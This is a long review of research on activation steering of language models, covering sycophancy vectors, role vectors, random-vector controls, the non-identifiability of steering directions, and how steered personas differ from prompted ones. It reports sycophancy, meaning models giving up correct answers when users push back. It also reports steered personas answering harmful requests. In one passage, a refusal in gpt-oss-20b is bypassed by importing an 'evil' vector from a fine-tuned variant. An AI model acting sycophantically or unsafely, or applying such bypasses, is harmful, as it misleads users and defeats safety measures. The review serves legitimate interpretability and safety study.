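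CAA needs hundreds of questions with labelled answers. Anthropic had already published suitable questions for sycophancy, but the researchers had GPT-4 write new sets for refusal and hallucination. The persona-vector pipeline later automated this work. It also averages activations over whole answers, whereas CAA reads them only at the answer letter.

### Later tests of the same method

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) found the same mismatch between multiple-choice and free answers in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, where they reran the published Llama 2 vectors with three AI judges. The judges' scores agreed closely with people's on 180 answers. The sycophancy vector again made free answers more sycophantic without increasing sycophancy on multiple-choice questions. The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice questions and none on free answers.

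One possible reason is that a vector taken from answer letters can partly represent the letters themselves. Gao and colleagues built vectors from questions about social norms in which C always stood for "expected" behaviour, then gave that meaning to a different letter. Steering still pushed the models mostly towards C. On another dataset, about moral judgements, steering followed the meaning instead of the letter. They did not run this check on sycophancy.

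The effect on free answers also appears in models other than Llama 2. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) applied CAA to four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On a judge's scale from 0 to 4, sycophancy in free answers averaged 2.29 without steering, 1.35 with the vector subtracted and 2.77 with it added. Nobody checked the judge's scores against human ratings.

Raj also built separate vectors from political questions and from questions about language-technology research, and tested each on the other subject. Vectors that worked reliably on their own subject typically kept a little under half their effect on the other. So some of what a sycophancy vector captures seems specific to the topic.

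Steering more strongly doesn't reliably produce a greater effect. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, tried a range of strengths on three models and three datasets. The average rank correlation between CAA's strength and its intended effect was −0.12, where 1 would mean that every increase in strength moved the model further in the intended direction. Their own method, which rescales activations within a space of 100 to 150 dimensions, reached 0.92, though they may have tuned it more carefully than CAA.

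### Vectors borrowed from other characters

In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (May 2026), Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues asked whether steering sycophancy requires a vector built from examples of it. They took role vectors from the public library that accompanies *The Assistant Axis*. Each vector is the model's average activation in a role minus its average activation by default. They expected three of the roles, Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge, to make a model less sycophantic. For comparison, they built a CAA sycophancy vector from about 2,000 question pairs.

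They tested Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B on 300 questions about philosophy, in which the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers. Gemma had a strong bias towards option A, so every question appeared in both orders. The main measure was the sycophancy logit:

sycophancy logit = log p(answer matching the user's opinion) − log p(other answer)

A logit of zero means the model is equally likely to choose either answer, and each additional point multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by about 2.7. Gemma started at 1.01 (odds of about 2.7 to 1) and Qwen at 3.00 (about 20 to 1). The table shows how each vector changed the logit and the percentage of sycophantic choices.

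| Vector | Gemma: logit | Gemma: sycophantic choices | Qwen: logit | Qwen: sycophantic choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA, subtracted | −0.88 | −8.9 points | −1.97 | −20.9 points |
| Skeptic, added | −0.71 | −9.6 points | −1.82 | −18.1 points |
| Devil's Advocate, added | −0.52 | −8.7 points | −2.27 | −16.6 points |
| Judge, added | −0.56 | −9.3 points | −1.70 | −4.4 points |
| Ten random vectors, average | −0.15 | +3.0 points | −0.76 | −1.6 points |

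On average, the three roles achieved 68% of CAA's reduction in the logit on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. Measured by the answers the models chose, the roles slightly beat CAA on Gemma (9.2 points against 8.9) but achieved only about 62% of its effect on Qwen (13.0 against 20.9). Judge greatly lowered Qwen's logit for the sycophantic answer but didn't often change which answer it chose.

Using the borrowed vectors still required data about sycophancy. Kelkar and colleagues used half of the questions to choose how strongly to apply each vector, then tested on the other half. They repeated this with several random splits. In each split, 12% to 15% of the test questions were also used to choose the strength in another split.

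A model could also score well on this test by disagreeing with everything. To check for that, the researchers gave Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims. With either the Skeptic or the Judge vector, Qwen gave the correct fact all 16 times, as it did without steering. With Devil's Advocate, three replies were too unclear to grade. This check was small, and the AI grader had information about which vector had produced each reply.

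### What random vectors reveal

Pushing a model's activations far enough in any direction can weaken its preferences. If the model strongly prefers the sycophantic answer, weaker preferences will look like less sycophancy. Kelkar and colleagues therefore also steered with ten random vectors, at the same strength they used for the roles.

On Gemma, the random vectors had little effect, and the three roles' effects were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the random average. On Qwen, the random vectors lowered the logit by 0.76 on average, about 39% of the roles' effect. Their effects also varied so much that the roles' were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the average, and a larger random sample would probably include some vectors that worked as well as the roles.

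The CAA vector, which was built to steer sycophancy, has the same problem. At the same setting, random vectors lowered Qwen's logit by 1.10, more than half of CAA's effect. Every role's effect was statistically significant compared with no steering, but the researchers did not test for a significant difference from random vectors.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a similar contrast on an unrelated task. In a Llama model, the intended vector had an effect of 0.82 on a normalised scale, while the comparison vectors had effects of at most 0.09. In a Qwen model, three vectors meant for other purposes had effects of 0.61 to 0.67, larger than the intended vector's 0.54.

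Qwen models are not always so easily disturbed, though. Raj found that random vectors had almost no effect on any of the four models in that study, including Qwen2.5-7B. Raj had excluded steering strengths that clearly damaged performance on three standard tests, so the difference may be due more to steering strength than to model family.

### Role names and angles

Adding the vectors for three agreeable roles, Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator, changed Gemma's logit by just 0.03 on average. If role names predicted behaviour, it should have made the model more sycophantic. Qwen is a poor test because it already chose the sycophantic answer 84% of the time, which left little room for an increase. At the chosen strength, the Pacifist vector also made Qwen repeat "the truth that is the truth" over and over.

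Two more critical roles, Scientist and Contrarian, behaved even less predictably. Adding either role's vector lowered sycophancy on Gemma, but on Qwen the reduction came from subtracting it. A developer could not have guessed from the name "Contrarian" whether to add or subtract the vector to make Qwen less sycophantic. The researchers left both roles out of the main averages and reported them in an appendix.

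The role vectors are also nearly orthogonal to the CAA vector, with absolute cosine similarities below 0.17, so they evidently do not just reproduce the CAA direction. By contrast, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports similarities of 0.89 to 0.96 between two vectors built specifically for sycophancy from related datasets.

This doesn't establish that the roles work by a different mechanism. In a space of about 5,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.014, so 0.17 can be a real overlap. A small shared component could also account for much of the effect if later layers are especially sensitive to it. Kelkar and colleagues did not run a controlled test that separated the shared component from the rest of each role vector. In Raj's experiments, the angle between two vectors only weakly predicted whether steering one behaviour would change another.

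### Looking for the moment a model gives in

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, studied a different kind of sycophancy, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions and replied to each answer with one of four scripted challenges, such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When the first answer was right, the models switched to a wrong one 41.8% and 43.1% of the time. They corrected a wrong first answer only about 13% of the time.

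The kind of pressure affected the two models in opposite ways. Qwen gave in most often to plain doubt (49.7%) and less often to a user who said the answer was upsetting (37.7%). Llama gave in to the upset user 52.4% of the time and to plain doubt 37.8% of the time.

The researchers then looked for a direction that would predict, before a model began its second answer, whether it was about to give in. For each question on which a model sometimes switched and sometimes held firm, they took its average activation before switching and subtracted its average activation before holding firm. They then averaged these differences to get a candidate direction.

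They judged it by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen case of switching scores higher along the direction than a randomly chosen case of holding firm. Suppose two switches score 3 and 1, and two holds score 2 and 0. The switch scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

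In an early trial on Qwen with 52 conversations, the AUROC was 0.81 on the conversations the researchers used to build the direction, but only 0.53 on questions left out of the calculation.

### Why few examples produce false directions

A difference in means will separate its own examples even if they are pure noise. Suppose 52 activations each contain 1,536 independent random numbers with variance 1, and someone labels half of them "switch" at random. Each activation is one of 26 in its group's average. When the researcher projects it onto the direction, it is partly multiplied by itself, which moves its score towards its own group by about

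1,536 / 26 ≈ 59.

The other 51 activations contribute random amounts with a standard deviation of about

√(51 × 1,536) / 26 ≈ 11.

The push from the activation itself is more than five times as large, so the two groups separate almost perfectly. New activations weren't part of either average and get no such push, so their AUROC is 0.5 on average. With 355 examples, the two figures fall to about 9 and 4, and the false separation shrinks. The effect is less extreme with real activations because their entries are correlated, which leaves fewer independent dimensions.

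The full results followed this pattern.

| AUROC | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| On the questions used to build the direction | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| On held-out questions | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Level to beat, from shuffled labels | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Control direction, on held-out questions | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Aamir and Bin Adil held out whole questions because conversations about the same question share most of their text. To see what the method produces from meaningless labels, they shuffled the labels within each question 20 times and repeated the whole procedure. Qwen's direction barely beat the shuffled-label results, and Llama's did not beat them. Both directions scored well below 0.70, the minimum the researchers had set in advance for a usable direction.

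The control direction perfectly distinguished prompts with a challenge from prompts without one, which confirms that the procedure can find a direction. But this was an easy case, since the prompts differed visibly in length and content. The procedure could still have missed a faint direction for giving in.

The researchers planned to steer only if the direction passed, and it didn't, so they never steered. Their result therefore doesn't directly contradict the steering experiments. A vector can change a behaviour without predicting when the behaviour will occur on its own. For example, nobody chose the Skeptic vector for its ability to detect sycophancy.

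### Different behaviours, sizes and moments

Agreeing with a user's philosophy and abandoning a correct trivia answer may depend on different representations. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared three behaviours, mostly on simple sums and facts. The model shows sycophantic agreement when it accepts a false claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5, and genuine agreement when it accepts a true one. It shows sycophantic praise when it calls the user brilliant, whatever the claim.

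In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in early layers, with a cosine of 0.99, but nearly at right angles by layer 25. The direction for praise was nearly at right angles to both throughout. Steering along one direction changed the corresponding behaviour and had little effect on the other two. The geometry was similar in models from 4 to 70 billion parameters.

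In this test, sycophantic agreement always endorses something false and genuine agreement something true, so the two directions may differ partly because the model distinguishes true statements from false ones. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave the link with honesty unresolved. Even so, a model steered with a vector that stops flattery could easily accept wrong sums as often as before.

Vennemeyer and colleagues' directions detected each behaviour with AUROCs above 0.9, far better than Aamir and Bin Adil's. Much of the gap is probably due to when each team read the activations. Vennemeyer and colleagues read them at the end of a sentence, after the agreement or praise was in the text, whereas Aamir and Bin Adil read them before the answer began, when its content may not yet have been determined.

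Model size could matter too. The models in the trivia study had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, while Kelkar and colleagues' had 27 and 32 billion. Larger models might represent giving in more clearly, but the studies also differ in behaviour, questions and method, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size. Running the trivia test on models of different sizes from one family would be more informative.

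### Steering attention heads

The residual stream may also be an awkward place to intervene. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (January 2026), Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues studied the same switch from a right answer to a wrong one in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that assign a weight to each entry of an activation, to classify conversations by whether the model switched. They then used the probes' weights as steering directions.

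A probe on Gemma's residual stream was 99.6% accurate. The example conversations include the model's second answer, so the probe may partly have detected an apology in that answer. Steering with the probe directions worked much less well, except in a small set of attention heads. The table shows how often each model abandoned a correct answer.

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
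| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Probe direction, MLP | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction, selected attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |

The Llama results again show why random vectors are a useful control. Steering the residual stream reduced switching slightly less than steering the attention heads in random directions. Only steering the selected heads with the probe directions did clearly better than the random control. Gemma's improvement is modest, and the published figures have no confidence intervals.

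Genadi and colleagues found that the 32 heads in Gemma with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the user's objection and the model's own apology, while the heads with the least accurate probes spread their attention more evenly. Steering may therefore work by making the model give less weight to the objection.

Despite this result, the residual stream could still carry a usable signal, because the heads add their output to it. Steering several heads makes separate adjustments at different points in the model, and one vector at one layer may not be able to reproduce them. Aamir and Bin Adil looked only at the residual stream, so they could have missed a signal that is clearer in particular heads.

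The benefit partly carried over to other quizzes. On MMLU questions, steering the heads cut Gemma's rate of abandoning correct answers from 52.0% to 44.4% and Llama's from 63.9% to 58.8%. A system prompt telling the model to stay truthful, which requires only a chat interface, did not lower Gemma's rate but lowered Llama's to 58.3%.

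## What a steered persona shows about the unsteered model

Kelkar and colleagues found that role vectors and a vector built specifically for sycophancy both made models less sycophantic, even though they were nearly orthogonal. So if adding a direction produces a trait, other directions may produce it too, and the model may use something else when it shows the trait without steering.

### Different vectors with the same effect

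Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, put the first of these problems in mathematical form. A logit is the score that a model converts into a token's probability, and the Jacobian, J, is a table of how much each logit changes when each entry of the activation changes slightly. For small steering strengths c,

new logits ≈ old logits + c · Jv.

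Suppose that Jn = 0 for some vector n, which means the output ignores small movements along n. Then

J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv,

so adding v + n has the same effect as adding v, to first order. All the vectors that the output ignores make up the null space of J. If there are any besides zero, infinitely many vectors steer the model exactly as v does, and the model's outputs can't show which one is "the" vector for the trait. Statisticians call such a quantity non-identifiable.

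Imagine that activations have three entries and the output reads only the first two. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) then act alike, but their cosine similarity is only

1 / (1 × √26) ≈ 0.2.

The vectors (1, 0, 5) and (1, 0, −5) also act alike, even though they point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −24/26, or about −0.92.

Two vectors that have the same effect in steering can give different readings in monitoring. Suppose (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) steer a model identically. The activation (2, 0, −1) still has a dot product of 2 with the first and −3 with the second.

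All the vectors equivalent to (1, 0, 0) have the same first two entries, and those entries produce the whole effect, so not every direction would have the same effect. A researcher who knows only what a vector does to the output can be right about the first two entries but still wrong about the third.

### Whether the output ignores any directions

The argument works only if J has a nonzero null space, which its shape doesn't guarantee. J has tens of thousands of rows, one per vocabulary token, and only a few thousand columns, one per activation entry, so it's possible that every direction affects some logit.

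Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact Jacobians for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and two other open models. In Llama's middle layers, the most amplified direction typically grew 100 to 1,000 times as much as the least amplified one. The ratio reached about a million in some early and late layers. Because these ratios are finite, no single layer completely erased a direction.

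The layers together come much closer to doing so. Fernando and Guitchounts measured effective rank, a count of directions that gives little weight to those that barely survive. From Llama's first layer to its last, the effective rank was about 7 out of a possible 4,096. In OLMo 3 7B, it fell from about 326 before training to 42 afterwards, so most of the narrowing comes from training.

Real models therefore seem to have many directions that barely affect the output, though a large enough change along one of them can still matter. If the output in the example gave the third entry a weight of 0.01 instead of zero, adding 5 to that entry would barely change the output, but adding 500 would change it a lot. The narrowing is probably weaker for persona vectors than the figure of 7 suggests, since researchers usually add them around the middle of the model, where fewer layers remain. Fernando and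 Guitchounts used contexts of a single token, which leaves out attention to earlier text.

The directions that the output ignores can also change from one prompt to the next. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) finds that, in four open models, the Jacobians for individual contexts differ from their average. If the output depends only on the first two entries on one prompt and only on the last two on another, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) give the same output only on the first prompt. *Shaped SAEs* (Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) finds that the average sensitivity of Gemma-2-2B's output drops off rapidly across directions, but cautions that the "quiet" directions may still matter in some contexts.

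### Weak evidence from random vectors

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the null space from activations on 200 prompts. The activations varied noticeably along about 60 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B and 116 to 139 in Qwen2.5-3B, and the researchers treated the remaining dimensions as having no effect on the output. But Ostrow and colleagues prove that an activation can vary little along a direction that strongly affects the output. If Venkatesh and Kurapath recorded one activation per prompt, they also couldn't have found more than 200 dimensions. They acknowledge that they did not verify the link with the Jacobian.

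Their main experiment covered five traits, including formality and truthfulness. They steered with v, then with v plus a random vector of length 1 at right angles to it, and scored the answers with classifiers. They measured the gap with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between the two average scores by the typical spread of the scores. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen; an effect below 0.2 is usually considered negligible. In a later test on several kinds of prompts, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which they attribute to noisy classifiers.

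We would expect a small gap if random vectors have little effect on a trait. Other researchers cite this weak effect as evidence that their own vector is special. The sum still contains all of v, so this experiment can't show that a very different vector would work in place of v.

A second test used random vectors of the same length as v and measured the logits directly. In Qwen, the formality vector moved the logits by 43.7, and adding a random vector moved them by another 40.9, so the random direction also affected the output.

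Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that adding a random vector to v changed the logits less than replacing v with one did. Much of this difference follows from geometry. If v and the random vector both have length L and are at right angles, adding the random vector moves the activation by L, while replacing v with it moves the activation by √2 × L. If the output were equally sensitive to every direction, the ratio of the first logit change to the second would be about 0.71. The ratios ranged from 0.67 to 0.73 for Qwen and were lower for Llama, from 0.47 to 0.68.

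The best evidence that different vectors can have equivalent effects comes from comparing each difference in means with the first principal component of the same activations. Their cosine similarity ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their effects on the classifier scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. The effects could also be similar because neither vector changed the trait much. The mathematical argument for this equivalence is sound, but these experiments don't establish how large the set of equivalent vectors is in practice.

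### Extra conditions that single out a vector

A researcher could choose the shortest of the equivalent vectors, which is (1, 0, 0) in the example. This gives a unique answer, but only by convention, since the third entry of the model's own activations may also change when the model shows the trait.

A difference in means depends on which answers the researcher collects, but it is unique for a given set. It includes the parts that don't affect the output. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) links unreliable steering to training pairs whose differences point in different directions, so their average represents none of them well.

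Another approach is to assume that any two texts differ in only a few concepts. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, this is enough to recover a separate vector for each concept, though not the vectors' lengths or order. Without the sparsity condition, the method recovers only mixtures of the concept vectors, and steering with one of them can change every concept.

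A researcher can also require more of a steered model's output than a higher trait score. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a search for interventions that would move a model's behaviour along a natural path. The interventions it found also followed the paths that the model's activations naturally take. Specifying the whole path of a behaviour may therefore rule out many vectors that a single score would not.

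### The same persona by prompt and by steering

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, tested whether a steered character behaves like a prompted one. They defined 25 personas using the Big Five personality dimensions and gave them to four models in three ways: a short description in the system prompt, the description plus five harmless example dialogues, and trait vectors added at strength 1. They sent the models harmful requests and measured how often a classifier judged the answer unsafe.

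| Model | Description | Description and examples | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3% | 5.9% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31.6% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.2% | 22.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.9% | 23.0% | 3.5% |

Steering was by far the least safe method for Llama, while a plain description was the least safe for the other three models. Personas that were risky when prompted in one model also tended to be risky when prompted in the others, but a persona's risk when prompted did not predict its risk under steering.

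The clearest reversal was in a highly conscientious and agreeable persona in Llama. Li and colleagues matched prompting and steering for how strongly the persona showed in harmless conversations, yet the persona gave unsafe answers 3.8% of the time when prompted and 81.8% when steered. A persona low in conscientiousness did not reverse, giving unsafe answers 41.4% of the time when prompted and 29.5% when steered. The conscientious persona was also the least safe under steering in only one of two reasoning models.

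The prompted result makes it more likely that the vector contains something besides conscientiousness, so the steered result may not show that conscientious characters are dangerous in Llama. Li and colleagues found that the vector points away from the model's refusal direction. General disruption may also account for some of Llama's high rate.

The two prompting methods produced similar activations, with cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.92 at the layers most relevant to safety. Some of this similarity is unsurprising, because both methods include the same description. Similar activations did not guarantee similar behaviour, since adding the examples cut Llama's unsafe answers by about two thirds. Steering produced activations much less similar to those from prompting, with cosine similarities of 0.11 to 0.20.

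Low similarity does not prove that behaviour will differ either, as the pair with a cosine of 0.2 in the three-entry example shows. But the safety results here also differed, so some of the difference between prompting and steering must have affected the output.

### Steering that imitates a prompt

The mismatch may arise because steering adds the same vector at every token and a prompt does not. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) ran models on the same answers with and without a persona prompt, then subtracted one set of activations from the other at each token. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others.

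They built a method that adjusts the strength for each token:

h + c · λ(h) · z, where λ(h) = max(h · w + b, 0)

Here z is the steering direction, and w and b determine how strongly to steer at activation h. Suppose w = (1, 0, 0) and b = −1. An activation of (3, 2, 0) gives λ = 2, so the method adds 2z when c = 1. An activation of (0.5, 2, 0) gives −0.5, which the formula replaces with zero, so the method adds nothing at that token. Training adjusts z, w and b to bring the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted ones.

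The researchers tested the method on the traits evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The table gives each method's average trait scores when its answers are as coherent as those from prompting.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant vector trained to imitate the prompt, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
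| Token-by-token strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant trained vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Token-by-token strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

With steering at one layer, varying the strength token by token raised the score by 9 to 25 points over a constant vector trained the same way. Steering at all layers made a bigger difference, and varying the strength then had little or no advantage.

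The researchers also measured how closely each method reproduced the prompt's effect on the activations. Steering with a constant vector at one layer left that layer's activations further from the prompted ones than not steering did, although later layers partly corrected the error. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, steering token by token at all layers matched the original prompt's activations more closely from layer 10 onwards than a differently worded prompt for the same trait did.

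A steered persona can closely resemble a prompted one inside the model if researchers train the steering to imitate prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte did not repeat the safety tests, so it is uncertain whether closer imitation would remove the differences that Li and colleagues found. All four models tested followed instructions about answer format less often with the all-layer version of the method trained to match activations than with prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that some instructions need more than one direction.

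Even perfect imitation would only show how a model behaves when someone asks it to play a character, not whether it would display the trait without being asked.

### Effects beyond the named trait

The trait's name can also be a poor description of what steering changes. In Sun and Zhang's trust game, forgiveness steering made the model sound more forgiving but act less so. Judging by the transcripts, the vector seems to have captured a way of talking about forgiveness that didn't lead to a forgiving choice. With strong steering, the model wrote about cautiously rebuilding confidence and sent its partner a small amount, around $30. Without steering, it was more likely to sympathise with the partner's difficulties and point to the possible gains from investing.

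Sun and Zhang also built a separate vector for expecting altruism from others. It had a larger effect on the model's predictions of what another player would give than the vector for the model's own altruism did. A researcher who steered with only one of these vectors could easily miss the difference between the model's own altruism and the altruism it expects from others.

Specificity is the extent to which steering changes only its target. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested this by steering Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 sparse-autoencoder features. Within a moderate range of strengths, steering did little harm to the model's general knowledge. But a feature that responds to discussions of gender bias increased the model's measured gender bias by 10% and its age bias by 13%. Across the same range, an anti-abortion feature changed the model's answers about immigration by 21.6%,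 compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigration itself. The text that activates a feature therefore doesn't reliably predict what steering with that feature will do. In limited tests, prompting had a comparable mix of intended and unintended effects.

Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish three kinds of specificity, which require steering to preserve unrelated abilities, closely related behaviour, and that related behaviour under unusual or adversarial inputs. They tested methods for making models refuse fewer harmless requests. Most methods largely preserved the first two, but all made the models less safe under adversarial prompts. A steered model can therefore seem to differ from the original in only one trait until it is tested on unusual or adversarial inputs.

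### Models that recover from steering

A steered answer also depends on how the rest of the model responds to the steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical topics while steering them towards an irrelevant subject. For each feature they steered with, they chose a strength at which first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100 for relevance.

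In one case, the researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B towards body positions throughout its explanation of probability. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. The second attempt scored 75, compared with 0 for the first, although it included a stray reference to a law of optics.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer and improved it in 3.8% of steered responses. The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, did so in under 1%. None of the 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart, so the behaviour was a response to steering. The judge counted only explicit restarts, so it may have missed cases where smaller models recovered without one.

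The model can evidently restart an off-topic answer based on the text alone, without detecting the change in its activations. When the researchers gave an unsteered copy the off-topic beginning of an answer, it restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time. The steered model restarted 2% to 3% of the time in the same comparison.

Why the model stays on topic after correcting itself is harder to explain. Steered continuations scored 8.7 with no opening text, 30.4 after a relevant opening, and 54.5 after the model's own correction, so relevant text accounts for about half of the improvement. Setting 26 features associated with self-correction to zero reduced the rate of successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%, while doing the same to random features did not reduce it.

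Larger models may resist steering more, but McKenzie and colleagues could not separate the effect of size from those of architecture and training. If they do, a weak result from steering a large model would be poor evidence that a direction is unimportant, because the model may have counteracted its effect. Researchers would also need to score the beginning and end of each answer separately, since an average over the whole answer could hide a recovery. However, explicit recovery, at 3.8%, is too rare to explain most failures of steering.

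A prompt telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised successful recoveries to 14.8%. Such resistance to steering could protect a model from someone tampering with its activations, but it could also weaken steering that developers use for safety. It may matter less for persona vectors, because a flattering answer can stay on topic and contain no obvious mistake for the model to correct.

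## Which access each method needed, and who had it

Anthropic ran its feature-steering test on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model it owns. Most other groups that changed a model's activations used models that anyone can download. In the table below, "read" and "write" refer to activations.

| Experiment | Models | Read | Write | Train weights | Autoencoder | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery of emergent misalignment (Betley and colleagues) | GPT-4o | No | No | Through a service | No | No |
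| Persona vectors (Chen and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Preventative steering (Chen and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Map of 53 traits (Zeng and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Assistant Axis and capping (Lu and colleagues) | Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
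| Toxic persona feature (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Similar features in open models (Vetter and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, two Gemma models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Role vectors against sycophancy (Kelkar and colleagues) | Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B | Only for the comparison vector | Yes | No | No | No |
| Search for a "capitulation direction" (Aamir and Bin Adil) | Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B | Yes | No | No | No | No |
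| Persona vectors during pretraining (Moskvoretskii and colleagues) | OLMo-3-7B, Apertus-8B | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

An interface for reading and writing activations would be enough to extract persona vectors, steer with them, build the Assistant Axis and test capping. Preventative steering also requires access to the training process, because the vector has to be applied during fine-tuning, and an ordinary fine-tuning service accepts only training examples.

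Training an autoencoder through such an interface would be awkward because of the volume of data. Arditi and Chen used 500 million activations for each autoencoder. In Llama-3.1-8B, where an activation has 4,096 entries, that is about 4 terabytes at two bytes per entry.

### Whether outsiders needed open weights

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in GPT-4o using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The service gave them only the tuned model's text, so they couldn't find out what had changed inside it. Wang and colleagues could examine those changes because they worked at OpenAI. Arditi and Chen, who were studying the same question at about the same time, had to use the open-weight models Llama and Qwen.

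Outsiders can't check OpenAI's explanation on the original model either. Vetter and colleagues found similar features in open models, which supports the general idea but doesn't show whether adding feature #10 to GPT-4o produces a misalignment score of 57%. Even the behavioural experiments will be harder to repeat once OpenAI stops accepting new fine-tuning jobs.

Insiders also did much of the work on open-weight models. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic co-wrote both *Persona Vectors* and *The Assistant Axis*, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind co-wrote the 2025 study of directions shared by misaligned models. Insiders had at least some access to closed models, but they may have chosen open-weight ones so that other groups could rerun the experiments, as Yoo and colleagues did with the axis, or to avoid revealing details of their employers' models.

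Chen and Arditi worked on persona vectors as Anthropic fellows, in a programme that pays non-employees to do research with company mentors. Whether such fellowship work counts as outside research depends on whether one looks at employment, money or access. Their experiments used public models, so a university group with the same idea and enough computing power could have run them.

Researchers with no tie to a developer were largely limited to open-weight models when developing these methods, because they had hardly any other way to see the activations of a capable assistant. Researchers at the developers also helped create the methods, and open weights mattered to their work too because independent groups could test it.

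Having the weights also lets researchers do things that a company might not permit through an interface. gpt-oss-20b refused to write "evil" examples, so Zeng and colleagues took an "evil" vector from a fine-tuned variant and added it to the original model. This worked, although some refusals still appeared in the model's written reasoning. Someone with bad intentions could do the same, and the researchers are withholding their safety-sensitive materials but plan to release the rest.

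### When the final weights are not enough

The May 2026 pretraining study by Moskvoretskii and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL was possible only because some developers publish unfinished versions of their models, called checkpoints. Most of the 17 OLMo checkpoints it used came from early in pretraining, when the researchers expected the vectors to appear. They tested each checkpoint's vectors by using them to steer that checkpoint in 20 situations that they had not used to build the vectors, generating ten continuations for each situation.

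Later checkpoints were generally better at acting out a trait on request, but some vectors from earlier checkpoints that rarely managed to do so steered as well as later vectors. A model may therefore represent a character well enough for steering before it can reliably write as that character.

The claim that vectors appear within 0.22% of pretraining depends on OLMo alone. The earliest available checkpoint for Apertus-8B, the other model, comes 1.4% of the way through pretraining, after 210 billion tokens. Vectors already worked by then, which is consistent with early formation, but testing the 0.22% figure in Apertus would require earlier checkpoints.

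The early vectors still steer the finished assistant. The researchers also applied them after each stage of its training: supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

Supervised fine-tuning made the model harder to steer towards impoliteness, which makes sense because the example conversations are polite. The effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors did not weaken until the preference stage, and reinforcement learning weakened them only slightly more. A researcher with only the pretrained and finished models would have seen the total change but not which stage caused it.

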